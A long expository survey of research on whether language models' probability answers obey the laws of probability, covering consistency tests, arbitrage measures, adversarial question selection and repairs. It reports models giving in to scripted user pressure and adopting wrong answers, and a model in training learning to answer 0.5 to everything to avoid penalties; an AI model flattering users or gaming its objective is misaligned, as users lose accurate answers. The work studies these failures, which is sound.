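In one item, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the prompt includes the sources' track records. The correct probability that one of them, the *Gazette*, is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the *Gazette* is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, which gives

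$$0.258\times0.114+0.742\times0.374=0.307.$$

Potash asked for each of these five probabilities in a separate call, so the model never saw its other answers. He then measured the difference, or residual, between the direct answer for $X$ and the value computed from the model's other answers. Residuals are in log-odds, where the log-odds of $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If a model gave the four component probabilities correctly but answered 0.35 for $X$, the residual would be about 0.2. Near a probability of ½, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

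Other items involve fault logs, tables of counts, and multi-part claims about invented people and companies. Some prompts state every number, while others use words such as "usually". Potash gave seven models the same 1,590 prompts and also asked some of the questions in three wordings.

The repeated wordings separate two causes of a large residual. A model whose answers shift with the wording can have residuals that scatter around zero, and averaging over wordings would reduce them. A model can also keep a similar residual under every wording, which Potash calls persistent incoherence. To estimate its typical size, he averaged each item's residual over the three wordings, squared it, took the mean over items, and subtracted the part that wording noise would produce by itself:

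$$\text{persistent}^2=\frac1n\sum_i \bar r_i^{\,2}-\frac{\sigma^2}{3}.$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is the average residual on item $i$ and $\sigma$ is the size of the wording noise. The last two columns of the table count residuals among 130 comparisons per model.

| Model | Mean residual | Wording noise | Persistent | At most 0.1 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 94 | 2 |
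| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 91 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 91 | 16 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 73 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 63 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 59 | 26 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 53 | 32 |

For the two most coherent models, the direct answer differs from the computed one by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual, but more of Gemini's persists under rewording, so asking again would help less with Gemini. The estimates of persistence are rough because they rest on only 83 comparisons. The 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.14 for Opus and from 0.10 to 0.40 for DeepSeek.

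DeepSeek V4-Pro is nearly exact on most items, with a median residual of 0.013, but some of its residuals are large. It has as many residuals of at most 0.1 as Opus, but four times as many above 0.5. Its 16 comparisons with residuals above 0.5 are an eighth of the total and contribute at least a third of its summed residuals. Its persistent incoherence is also larger than its mean residual, which is possible because squaring gives large residuals more weight.

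One of DeepSeek's errors shows how such a failure can arise. A prompt gave counts for 300 batteries from two production lines and asked how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if a technician imposed slow charging on it. Technicians had mostly used slow charging on the line with the better batteries. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, the share of slow-charged batteries that kept their capacity, without adjusting for this difference between the lines. But it also gave the right probability for each line, and those answers imply 0.605.

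The size of the residual depends heavily on the type of item. On the fault logs and news reports that state every number, no model's mean residual exceeds 0.055. On claims with several parts and evidence described only in words, the mean ranges from 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.80 for Haiku. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the differences. DeepSeek reasoned for about 16,900 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, compared with 400 for GPT-6.1 Sol. When a different wording of the same question led a model to reason for longer, its residual did not change on average.

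Direct answers also tend to be less accurate when the residual is large. Within each model, the correlation between the size of the residual and the error of the direct answer is between 0.40 and 0.62. Some correlation is unavoidable, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But a large residual doesn't show which estimate is worse. When the two differ widely, the worse one is usually the direct answer for Gemini and the computed value for Haiku and DeepSeek.

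### The method of elicitation

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on 160 items. Each item has three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. For example, one sentence may imply another, contradict it, or do neither. For each label, they asked Jev whether that label applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied.

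Over 480 pairs, the sum of Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, which corresponds to an arbitrage profit of 0.032. Random variation between repeated calls would account for only about 0.013 of the gap. Jev's probabilities for the three separate labels summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. It gave single labels an average probability of 0.380, whereas coherence requires ⅓. This excess of 0.047 counts once in a negation pair but three times in the sum over the labels, which is why the latter differs from 1 by much more.

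For comparison, Li and colleagues tested an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on the same statements and their negations, and obtained its probabilities in two ways. The average gap was 0.293 when they used the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word, and 0.122 when they asked it to write down its probabilities. For a statement and its negation, which should sum to 1, the next-word probabilities summed to 0.74 on average and the written ones to 1.05.

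The average can also mislead for the written probabilities. Their gap exceeded 0.1 in only 11.9% of pairs, compared with 19.0% for Jev, yet their average gap was almost twice as large as Jev's. Most of the written answers were 0.05 or 0.95, so when two answers were inconsistent, the gap was usually large. For example, if the model gives 0.95 to both a statement and its negation, the gap is 0.90.

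Extreme answers can also make a model look coherent. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) gave a reasoning model two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Answering the full question correctly requires answering the second step correctly, so a coherent model can't be more confident about the full question than about the second step when given the director's name. The model broke this rule in 4.9% of cases when it rated its own answers, and in 31% when the researchers measured its confidence as the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed.

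The lower figure is misleading because the model rated nearly all of its answers as almost certain, and two numbers close to 1 rarely differ by much. The same ratings badly violated another law. When the model answered a factual question several times and rated each answer, its ratings of the different answers should have summed to 1, but the sum was off by about 5 on average. The higher figure is also flawed, because it assumes that the share of agreeing answers reflects the model's confidence, and a share out of 16 varies by chance, which alone produces some violations.

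A measured violation therefore depends on both the model and the elicitation format. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, caution that a failure to behave rationally may reflect the phrasing or the method of evaluation instead of a lack of ability. This distinction matters less to someone who will use the model in the tested format, because the probabilities measured in the test are the kind they will get.

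### Some rules are easier to keep

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested whether models give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. In English, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never did, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%. The same five models did much worse when the evidence for an outcome grew stronger or weaker in steps, with their probabilities moving in the wrong direction in 28% to 33% of comparisons. Across ten languages, this rate ranged from 26% to 47% for the three models tested.

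The second test measures whether new evidence moves the model's probabilities in the direction the researchers expect, which is not strictly a test of coherence. Suppose a model gives a start-up a 60% chance of success, and 55% after being told that the founder has ten years of experience. This seems unreasonable, but some probability distribution produces both numbers, so the arbitrage profit is 0.

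Cho and Koshiyama also tested whether models' probabilities for success and failure sum to 100%, as the laws of probability require. They described 60 everyday situations, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked separately how likely success and failure were. Sonnet 4.6's two answers summed to 92% on average, although it made no errors on "A and B" in English. GPT-5.4's summed to 110%. When the prompt stated the probability of success, the bias disappeared in every model they tested.

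The rule for "A and B" is easier to satisfy because it is an inequality. If the right probabilities are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for "A and B", a model could be wrong by 0.15 on each without breaking the rule. The rule for success and failure is an equality, so an error in one answer breaks it unless the other has an equal and opposite error. This probably also helps explain why o1-mini failed the negation check more than twice as often as the check on "and".

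### Averages and rare failures

Yuan and colleagues' average squared gap of 0.047 could mean that every pair of answers had a gap of 0.22, like the even model described earlier, or that 4.7% of pairs had a gap of 1 and the rest had none, like the concentrated model. Medians and counts above a threshold are more informative. In Andrews and Sarkar's test on 100 days of stock data, for example, the average arbitrage profit was only 0.002, but the profit was at least 0.01 on six days.

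The choice of questions also affects the results. Potash left out items whose true probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9, where he expected coherence to be trivial. Cho and Koshiyama reviewed the wording of any situation where the sum of the two answers differed from 100% by more than 20 points on average across models. This is a sensible way to catch badly written questions, but it could also remove situations that most models handle badly.

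Even a perfectly representative sample provides little evidence about rare failures. Cho and Koshiyama's test of "A and B" has 50 questions. If those were 50 independent checks and a model passed them all, its true failure rate could still be as high as 6% (at 95% confidence). A failure that affects one linked set in a thousand has a 91% chance of being missing from a sample of 90 sets. A sample of 5,000 sets would almost certainly include that failure, but would have a 99.5% chance of missing one that affects one set in a million.

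## How much worse are the answers when questions are chosen to expose contradictions?

A random sample of questions will usually miss a rare contradiction, so some researchers pick questions that are more likely to expose one. In several studies, this made violations about ten times larger or more common than in those studies' baselines. Some researchers only add a remark to the prompt or change the question's format. Others choose each new question based on the model's earlier answers, which can expose more contradictions.

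### More linked events

Andrews and Sarkar took 100 stock-days, each a particular stock on a particular date, and divided the next day's return into four ranges. These ranges combine into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, and they asked 15 models about each event in a separate session. The average arbitrage profit ran from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, whose contradictions can be found without searching for them. The models were much closer in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216.

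They ran their other experiments on GPT-OSS-120B, where the baseline is 0.002. In one experiment, the prompt showed the past returns of two stocks, and they added 16 questions about both stocks at once, such as whether both would fall by more than one standard deviation. The extra questions raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the baseline itself.

Part of that rise is automatic, because adding questions to a linked set can never lower its arbitrage profit. To remove this effect, Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of the same size, each with four questions about single events and four about joint events. In half of the sets, the joint events together made up one of the single events, so their probabilities had to sum to its probability. In the other half, the joint events belonged to different single events. The tighter link in the first half raised the average profit by 0.001 for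 two stocks and 0.002 for two days.

Distant dates also made the answers less coherent. When the questions were about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, the average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, about four times the baseline.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, had found that richer links between questions had a similar effect on GPT-4. Its violation score exceeded 0.2 on 10.9% of the pairs that tested negation, but on 58.8% of the sets that tested Bayes' rule, which requires $P(A\mid B)\,P(B)=P(B\mid A)\,P(A)$. The difference is smaller than it looks because they scored Bayes' rule by the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of only 0.04 scores 0.2.

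### Irrelevant remarks

Andrews and Sarkar also kept the 14 events and added a short note from the person asking. At least six of the seven notes, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way," significantly increased the average profit. The two largest increases, both about tenfold, came from a note expressing optimism about the stock and one in which the person gave a gut feeling of "around 70%" but admitted knowing little about forecasting.

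A slight pull towards 70% would be enough to cause an increase this large. Suppose the model moves every answer 5% of the way to 0.70. The probabilities of the four ranges then sum to $0.95+4\times0.035=1.09$ instead of 1. A bettor who sells the model a quarter of a ticket on each range gains 0.0225, about ten times the baseline. The note might reasonably change the forecast, but a coherent model can raise the probability of one range only by lowering that of another.

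Relevant information had mixed effects on the profit. A table of how often past returns had fallen in each range lowered it, naming the company raised it slightly, and adding a news headline raised it a lot. Random variation explains little of the baseline incoherence, since 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs.

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the profit fell almost to zero. Someone looking for contradictions should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions, as different users would.

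### The same statement in two formats

The theorem about two authors with different styles predicts that a model can be coherent within each format and still contradict itself between formats. Dragonevskiy measured incoherence within and between formats in four small open models, using 600 linked sets. Most of the sets tested negation, rewording, statements joined by "and", or chains such as "A is higher than B, and B is higher than C". The models had to answer yes or no in Russian in one format, true or false in English in another, and with a numbered choice in Russian in a third.

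Dragonevskiy had decided beforehand to abandon the project if the median profit within formats was below 0.05 for every model, and it was. But a second look at the data showed that a bettor could make much larger profits by buying a statement in one format and selling it in another. The table compares profits within and across formats, and its last two columns cover the yes/no and true/false formats.

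| Model | Median profit within a format | Mean profit between formats | Statements with a profit above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

A profit above 0.25 means the model's two probabilities for the same statement differ by more than 0.5. For the 7B model (7 billion parameters), this happened with about one statement in eight.

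Comparing the columns overstates the effect of changing the format, because a median ignores the worst cases and a mean includes them. The two formats also differ in both language and answer form, so we can't tell which matters more. Some of the gap could also come from misreading the answers. Dragonevskiy took each probability from the first word of the model's reply, and discarded an initial run because a clash between answer labels had inverted some results. The numbered format was unusable because its answers barely correlated with those in the other two.

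The near-zero medians also don't rule out large failures on one pattern. A model that gave every statement a probability of 1 would be perfectly coherent on rewording, "and" and chains, because all the statements in those patterns can be true together. It would fail only on negation, where the profit would be 0.5, the maximum for a pair. If the four patterns were equally common, the median profit would be 0.

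Something like this seems to have happened with the 7B model. In every pattern, about nine in ten of its answers were below 0.05 or above 0.95, even though many of the statements were about fictional things. Dragonevskiy concludes that part of its apparent coherence is just extreme confidence. On negation alone, its median profit was 0.038 in Russian and 0.105 in English. SmolLM3-3B gave more sensible answers, which were confident about real things and less so about fictional ones.

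A questioner could profit even more by choosing the topic. On negation and rewording, the median profit against the 7B model was 0 for questions about capital cities, but 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers. The model contradicted itself mostly on facts it didn't reliably know.

### Rewording and negation

Larger models also have similar weaknesses. Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 families of five questions for *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. Each family has an original question and four versions that change its logical form or grammar. The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined", and a family counts as consistent only if the model answers all five questions correctly.

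GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but only 86.6% of families were consistent. A family is consistent only if all five answers are right, so independent errors at the same 1.1% rate on every version would have left about 94.6% of families consistent. The further drop to 86.6% suggests that the new versions were harder for the model.

Difficulty depended strongly on the type of question. All families on multi-step inference were consistent, but only half of those on nested negation were. One nested-negation question has three negations in front of the statement that cats are mammals. Two cancel out, leaving one, so the answer is "no".

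With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4's consistency on nested negation rose from 50% to 94%. But on questions about "all" and "some" it fell from 92% to 20%, because the model wrongly answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions. Consistency over all families stayed at 86.6%, but a questioner who knew the weakest category could now make the model fail on 80% of families instead of 50%.

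These percentages aren't strictly rates of incoherence, because "cannot be determined" is not a probability and a family also fails if the model is consistently wrong about all five versions. Some failures are incoherent, though. If we read "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, answering "yes" to a statement and "no" to its double negation allows a profit of 0.5.

### Sure-loss bets in separate chats

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, wrote forecasting questions to expose violations of three laws of probability, with ten scenarios for each law. Some pairs of questions covered an event and its negation, and others described the same event in two ways. The third type used six increasingly demanding thresholds, so the probabilities should never rise from one threshold to the next.

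For nearly every combination of model and law, more than half of the scenarios produced a sure-loss bet when the questions were asked in separate chats. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. These sum to 1.23, which allows an arbitrage profit of 0.115. The model also gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%.

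When Filbry and colleagues asked the same questions in a single chat, where the model could see its earlier answers, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4, an open model from Google. GPT-OSS-120B could also see its earlier answers when it received all 14 stock questions together.

The rates in separate chats are high partly because the test is strict. Any deviation counts, however small, and a threshold scenario fails if even one of its 15 pairs is in the wrong order. A few pairs of wordings are also not quite equivalent. In one pair, one wording asks whether courts will "block" restrictions on mail-in ballots and the other asks whether they will "strike down" the restrictions, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

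### Pressure within a conversation

Keeping the questions in one conversation helps with coherence, but it also lets the user argue with the model. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 200 questions with reasoning switched off. A scripted user then pushed a particular answer three times, and this answer was wrong whenever the question had a known answer. They left out conversations in which the model had given that answer before any pressure.

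The models adopted the wrong answer they were pushed toward in 1.3% of conversations about well-established facts and 29.7% of those about difficult logic puzzles. The number of clues needed to rule out that answer helps explain the difference. In paired questions about the same puzzle, the models adopted the wrong answer 6.4% of the time when a single clue ruled it out, and 29.7% of the time when refuting it took at least four clues, and sometimes sixteen.

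On these difficult puzzles, the models gave in 35.5% of the time when they couldn't solve the puzzle and 3.5% of the time when they could. Yang and colleagues retested two models with maximum reasoning effort, and neither adopted the wrong answer to a reasoning question. Their earlier rates on difficult puzzles were 19.2% and 12.5%.

The style of argument hardly mattered. Plain repetition worked in 15.0% of conversations, slightly more often than emotional appeals or fallacies. A hostile user would therefore gain much more by choosing the right question than by arguing cleverly about it.

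Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, challenged nine reasoning models for eight rounds whenever their first answer was correct. Claude 4.5 had the highest initial accuracy, at 94.9% of 700 questions, but was also the least steady, giving a wrong answer at some point in 52% of the conversations that followed. GPT-OSS-120B had a lower initial accuracy, at 88.7%, but later gave a wrong answer in only 5% of conversations. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was one of the two most effective challenges for every model, while claiming to be an expert was the least effective overall.

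An earlier study by the same team, *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025), examined when a model first answers wrongly. Across 36,951 turns with nine models, the risk of a first error rose sharply when the content of a challenge changed abruptly from the previous one. A statistical model based on such signals could flag most failing conversations several turns before the first error.

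All three studies count changed answers, and changing an answer need not break any law of probability. Suppose a model is 90% sure of an answer, and users object to 40% of its wrong answers but only 5% of its right ones. After an objection, the probability that the answer is right is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.05}{0.9\times0.05+0.1\times0.4}\approx0.53.$$

A perfectly coherent model could go from near certainty to doubt after one objection. In the experiments, the scripted user objects to every correct answer, but the conversation contains no sign of this.

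To show incoherence, researchers have to compare the size of the change with what Bayes' rule allows. *BASIL* (2025) asks for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, with a third party's opinion and with the user's opinion, then measures the deviation from Bayes' rule with and without the opinion. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Atwell and colleagues that models move too far towards the user's belief. Such overshooting is incoherent, whereas the percentages above include both incoherent changes and reasonable updates.

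### Searching for the largest violation

In all the tests so far, the researchers wrote their questions or challenges in advance. A stronger questioner uses the violations already found to choose the next question. Fluri and colleagues did this in 2023 with Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. It rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If there are no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same.

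They first tested random positions. Then they used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the positions with the largest rating gaps and varies them to produce new candidates. The table shows how often the gap exceeded each size.

| Gap in rating above | Random positions | Genetic algorithm, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5% to 8.9% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7% to 3.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9% to 1.2% |
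| 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08% to 0.2% |

In the first run, gaps above 0.75 were nine times as common as in random positions, and in the second about twenty times as common. Gaps above 1, which is half of the whole scale, appeared only in the second run. Gaps above 0.05, however, were less common than in random positions, so counting all of them would have made the engine look more consistent on the positions chosen to expose contradictions.

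Eight times as much search per position reduced the engine's failures on random positions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

Fluri and colleagues also compared random and targeted rewording of the facts given to a model that predicts whether a legal case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact reversed the prediction only if the original probability was close to 50%. Rewording the fact to which the model gave the most weight reversed half of the predictions of "no violation" and 7% of the predictions of "violation", although the meaning of the fact hadn't changed.

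Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, used automated search to alter prompts and reduced language models' average stated confidence by up to 30%. The models they tested were no newer than the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3, and the search aimed to lower confidence in single answers, not to maximise the violation of coherence across linked questions. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes an attack closer to this second aim, on models that predict chess moves. The attacker plays whichever legal move makes the model give the highest probability to an illegal reply. Any probability above 0 for that reply is incoherent under the rules of chess.

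Published searches for the largest arbitrage profit against current language models seem to be rare, and the worst violations found so far are only lower bounds on the worst that exist. For questions about arithmetic, the earlier argument about the program $R$ gives a high lower bound. If a language model always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same prompt, some question allows an arbitrage profit of at least 0.5 against it, however well it has done on every test.

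## Do repairs hold for questions they were not built for?

Putting all 14 stock questions in one prompt made GPT-OSS-120B almost perfectly coherent, but this only helps someone who already knows which questions are linked. Other repairs correct the answers afterwards, penalise contradictions during training, or build the laws of probability into the network. They reduce violations on the sets of linked questions their designers chose, but results on other sets are mixed.

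### Correcting answers afterwards

Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.7. The nearest coherent numbers are 0.4 and 0.6. Switching to them lowers the total squared error whether the statement is true or false:

| Answers | Total error if the statement is true | Total error if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.25 + 0.49 = 0.74 | 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 |
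| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that for any incoherent list of judgments, some coherent list has a lower total error in every possible world. If a list is already coherent, every other list has a higher total error in at least one world. The theorem covers squared error, log loss and any other continuous scoring rule under which only honest reporting minimises a forecaster's expected score. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives conditions under which exactly one coherent list is nearest to an incoherent one, which makes the correction well defined.

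For squared error the proof is short. Let $q$ be the model's answers, $\pi$ the nearest coherent list, and $w$ the truth, written as a list of 0s and 1s. Then

$$\|\pi-w\|^2\le\|q-w\|^2-\|q-\pi\|^2.$$

The coherent lists form a convex body that contains both $\pi$ and $w$. If the angle at $\pi$ between the directions to $q$ and to $w$ were less than 90°, a small step from $\pi$ towards $w$ would stay in the body and end closer to $q$, so $\pi$ would not be the nearest point to $q$. The angle is therefore at least 90°, and the inequality follows as in Pythagoras' theorem.

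The guaranteed gain is the squared distance to the nearest coherent list, which is $0.1^2+0.1^2=0.02$ in the example.

Someone who can check only a few questions at a time can still lower the squared error in every world by enforcing only the local laws, because, as Dragonevskiy points out, the argument works for any closed convex set that contains every world.

The theorem holds no matter who picks the questions, but it covers only the total error on the corrected set. In the example, if the statement is true, moving the first answer from 0.5 to 0.4 raises its squared error from 0.25 to 0.36, so a user who asked only that question gets a worse answer.

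The theorem also doesn't guarantee more right answers. Dragonevskiy corrected 206 pairs of answers from a small Qwen model that had not been trained for coherence. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a statement and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of two versions of the same statement. If the model gives a true statement a probability of 0.55 in one version and 0.35 in the other, correcting both to 0.45 lowers the total squared error from 0.625 to 0.605. But both answers are then below ½, so the first no longer counts as right.

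### Repairing one law at a time

Paleka and colleagues turned this kind of correction into a forecaster called ArbitrageForecaster. Given a question, it writes a linked question, such as the negation, and asks a language model both. It then finds the coherent probabilities that would earn a bettor the largest guaranteed profit against the model's answers, and returns the one for the original question. It can also run on its own output for several rounds.

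They tested it with GPT-4o mini on questions written from news articles. Lower is better in every column, and the scores use their logarithmic measure of violation.

| Law used in the repair | Score on that law, before and after | Average score on all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation, four rounds | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Rewording, four rounds | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
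| Total probability, four times | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each repair made forecasts more consistent with the law it used, but its effect on accuracy and the other checks depended on the law. Repairing negation made forecasts less accurate and more than doubled the average violation on one of the conditional checks, from 0.062 to 0.131. The share of sets that failed the check on "and" rose from 20% to 65%. Repairing the law of total probability lowered the average violation on all nine of the other checks, including negation, but the share of pairs that failed the negation check rose from 43% to 53%. Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement in accuracy or on other checks.

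The projection theorem doesn't rule out these failures, because it covers the total error on a linked set, while ArbitrageForecaster returns only one answer from the set. If the model is better at a question than at its negation, mixing the two answers makes the returned one worse. The rise in the Brier score suggests that this happened, and that GPT-4o mini's Brier score on the negated questions was roughly 0.22 or higher. Averaging the answers to two wordings of a question carries less of this risk, because the wordings are probably about equally hard.

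A repair can also break a law that the original probabilities satisfied. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.40 and "A and B" 0.35, so the conjunction is less likely than A, as it should be. The model also gives "not A" 0.80 and "not both A and B" 0.65. Repairing negation lowers A to about 0.29 but leaves "A and B" at 0.35, which makes the conjunction more likely than A.

The repaired forecaster may even violate the law used in the repair, because it adjusts the answer to each question using a different related question. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording and 0.7 to a rewording of that rewording. The repair averages each probability with the next and returns about 0.55 for the question and 0.65 for the first rewording, so the two still differ by 0.1.

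More rounds of repair help, and Paleka and colleagues prove that the violation goes to zero on the linked sets that the forecaster itself writes, provided the answers to every question settle at values strictly between 0 and 1. The proof does not cover linked questions that a user words differently. Using all ten laws would take 49 model calls per question for one round and $49^4$, or about 5.8 million, for four. Paleka and colleagues estimated the cost per question at about two cents for one round and $2,500 for four.

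### Training against a bettor

Correcting answers one set at a time leaves the model itself unchanged. Dragonevskiy instead trained models to give coherent answers in the first place, using the loss

$$\text{task loss}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\text{bettor's profit}]+\mu\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p-t)^2\big].$$

The task loss rewards correct answers to factual questions. The bettor makes the most profitable bet on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in two formats. The last term penalises the squared difference between the model's probability $p$ and the truth value $t$ for each statement in the bets where $t$ is known.

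The first experiment, E-A1, left out the last term. Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B four times with the bettor and four times without it, and tested each resulting model on new statements. The median violation on negation was 0.003 with the bettor and 0.331 without. But in two of the four runs with the bettor, the model's answers about chains of comparisons became no better than guesses.

The models in these runs had learned an easy way to avoid losing bets. A model that gives every statement a probability of 0.5 is coherent on negation and across formats, and so is one that gives extreme probabilities that agree with each other but not with the facts. Dragonevskiy found both patterns. The task loss rewarded accuracy only on separate factual questions, so training did not reward accuracy on the statements in the bets. Paleka and colleagues had warned that answering 50% to everything passes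 their checks on negation, rewording and total probability.

The next experiment, E-A1b, added the accuracy term and used ten runs for each kind of training. A later experiment, E-A3, repeated the training with the accuracy term but no bettor, to separate the effect of the accuracy term from that of the bettor.

| Training | Median violation on negation | Mean profit between formats |
|---|---|---|
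| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Task loss only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Task loss and accuracy term | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Task loss, accuracy term and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

With all three terms, the median violation on negation was about 190 times smaller than with the task loss alone. The accuracy term alone reduced it by a factor of 2.4, because it pulls the probability of a statement towards $t$ and that of its negation towards $1-t$, which are coherent targets. Adding the bettor reduced it by a further factor of about 80. The accuracy term alone did not reduce incoherence between formats, which fits Dragonevskiy's argument that removing this incoherence requires a term that compares answers across contexts.

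Training for coherence didn't reduce accuracy this time. The model answered 84.8% of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83.2% after training on the task loss alone, and eight of the ten runs met the standard for stability. The accuracy term may not be the only reason the model didn't collapse, because E-A1b also used a smaller $\lambda$ and kept the best version of the model from each run. Four more runs with the original $\lambda$ also avoided collapse, so the smaller $\lambda$ doesn't explain this, but keeping the best version could have helped.

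### How far the training carries over

The bettor in these experiments always bet on two answers at a time. Training at this level still reduced violations of a law that links three statements, "A is higher than B, B is higher than C, so A is higher than C", contrary to Dragonevskiy's prediction for laws of this kind. The mean violation on such chains fell from 0.0036 before training to 0.0015, while training on the task loss alone raised it to 0.020. However, the chains used the same relations as the bets, and the violation was small to begin with. In E-A1, results on statements joined by "and" did not change beyond noise.

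A new wording of negation gives a more direct test. Dragonevskiy repeated the training on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini with the Russian for "it is not the case that", then tested the model with the Russian for "it is false that". The median violation was 0.0052, much lower than the 0.126 for a model trained without the bettor, but still almost 700 times higher than on the wording used in training.

The median also misses much of the incoherence that remained in the Phi-3.5 results. On the trained wording, the median violation on negation was zero to four decimal places, but the mean fell only from 0.221 to 0.076. The violation on a statement and its negation can't exceed 0.5, so at least 15% of the pairs must still have been incoherent. A questioner who could find those pairs would gain almost as much as before.

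The training was less reliable on a larger model. In experiment E-A2, Dragonevskiy trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same settings. The median violation on negation fell from 0.118 to zero, but the profit between formats fell by a factor of 1.9, just short of the target of 2. The training also failed the criteria for accuracy and stability, because one of the four runs collapsed to 51.3% accuracy on facts and another narrowly missed the threshold. None of the four later runs with a changed $\lambda$ or $\mu$ collapsed, but four runs are too few to establish that these changes reliably prevent collapse.

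All of this training relied on templates with known logical links, but ordinary text doesn't come with a list of valid bets. E-A2 therefore also replaced the exact bettor with a small neural network that had to choose among four genuine bets and four decoys, such as a statement paired with the negation of an unrelated one. The network received the model's probabilities and simple features of the text, but not which bets were valid. It learned to put 75% of its stakes on genuine bets, up from about 50%, and the language model trained against it became as coherent as with the exact bettor. But the decoys still came from templates, and Dragonevskiy has not tested the method on free text.

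### Rules built into the network

A penalty makes violations less common, but a network's design can make some of them impossible. In 2020 Eleonora Giunchiglia and Thomas Lukasiewicz proposed such a network for labels that form a hierarchy. Its final layer replaces each label's score with the highest score among that label and everything below it. If the raw scores for a photograph are 0.3 for "dog" and 0.2 for "mammal", "mammal" is raised to 0.3. The network therefore can't score "dog" above "mammal" for any photograph, including unusual ones and ones chosen by an adversary.

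If the hierarchy is the only rule, the resulting probabilities are fully coherent. We can show this by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and counting a label as true if its probability is at least that number. Every draw gives a world that respects the hierarchy, and each label is true with its stated probability.

The guarantee stops at the listed rules. If the network gives 0.6 to "the main animal is a dog" and 0.6 to "the main animal is a cat", taking the highest score does nothing to stop the two from adding up to 1.2. Semantic probabilistic layers, which Kareem Ahmed and colleagues introduced in 2022, can enforce such a rule by giving zero weight to every world that breaks it and rescaling the rest. If the raw scores are independent, the four worlds start with these weights:

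| World | Raw weight | After applying the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Dog only | 0.24 | 0.375 |
| Cat only | 0.24 | 0.375 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0 |

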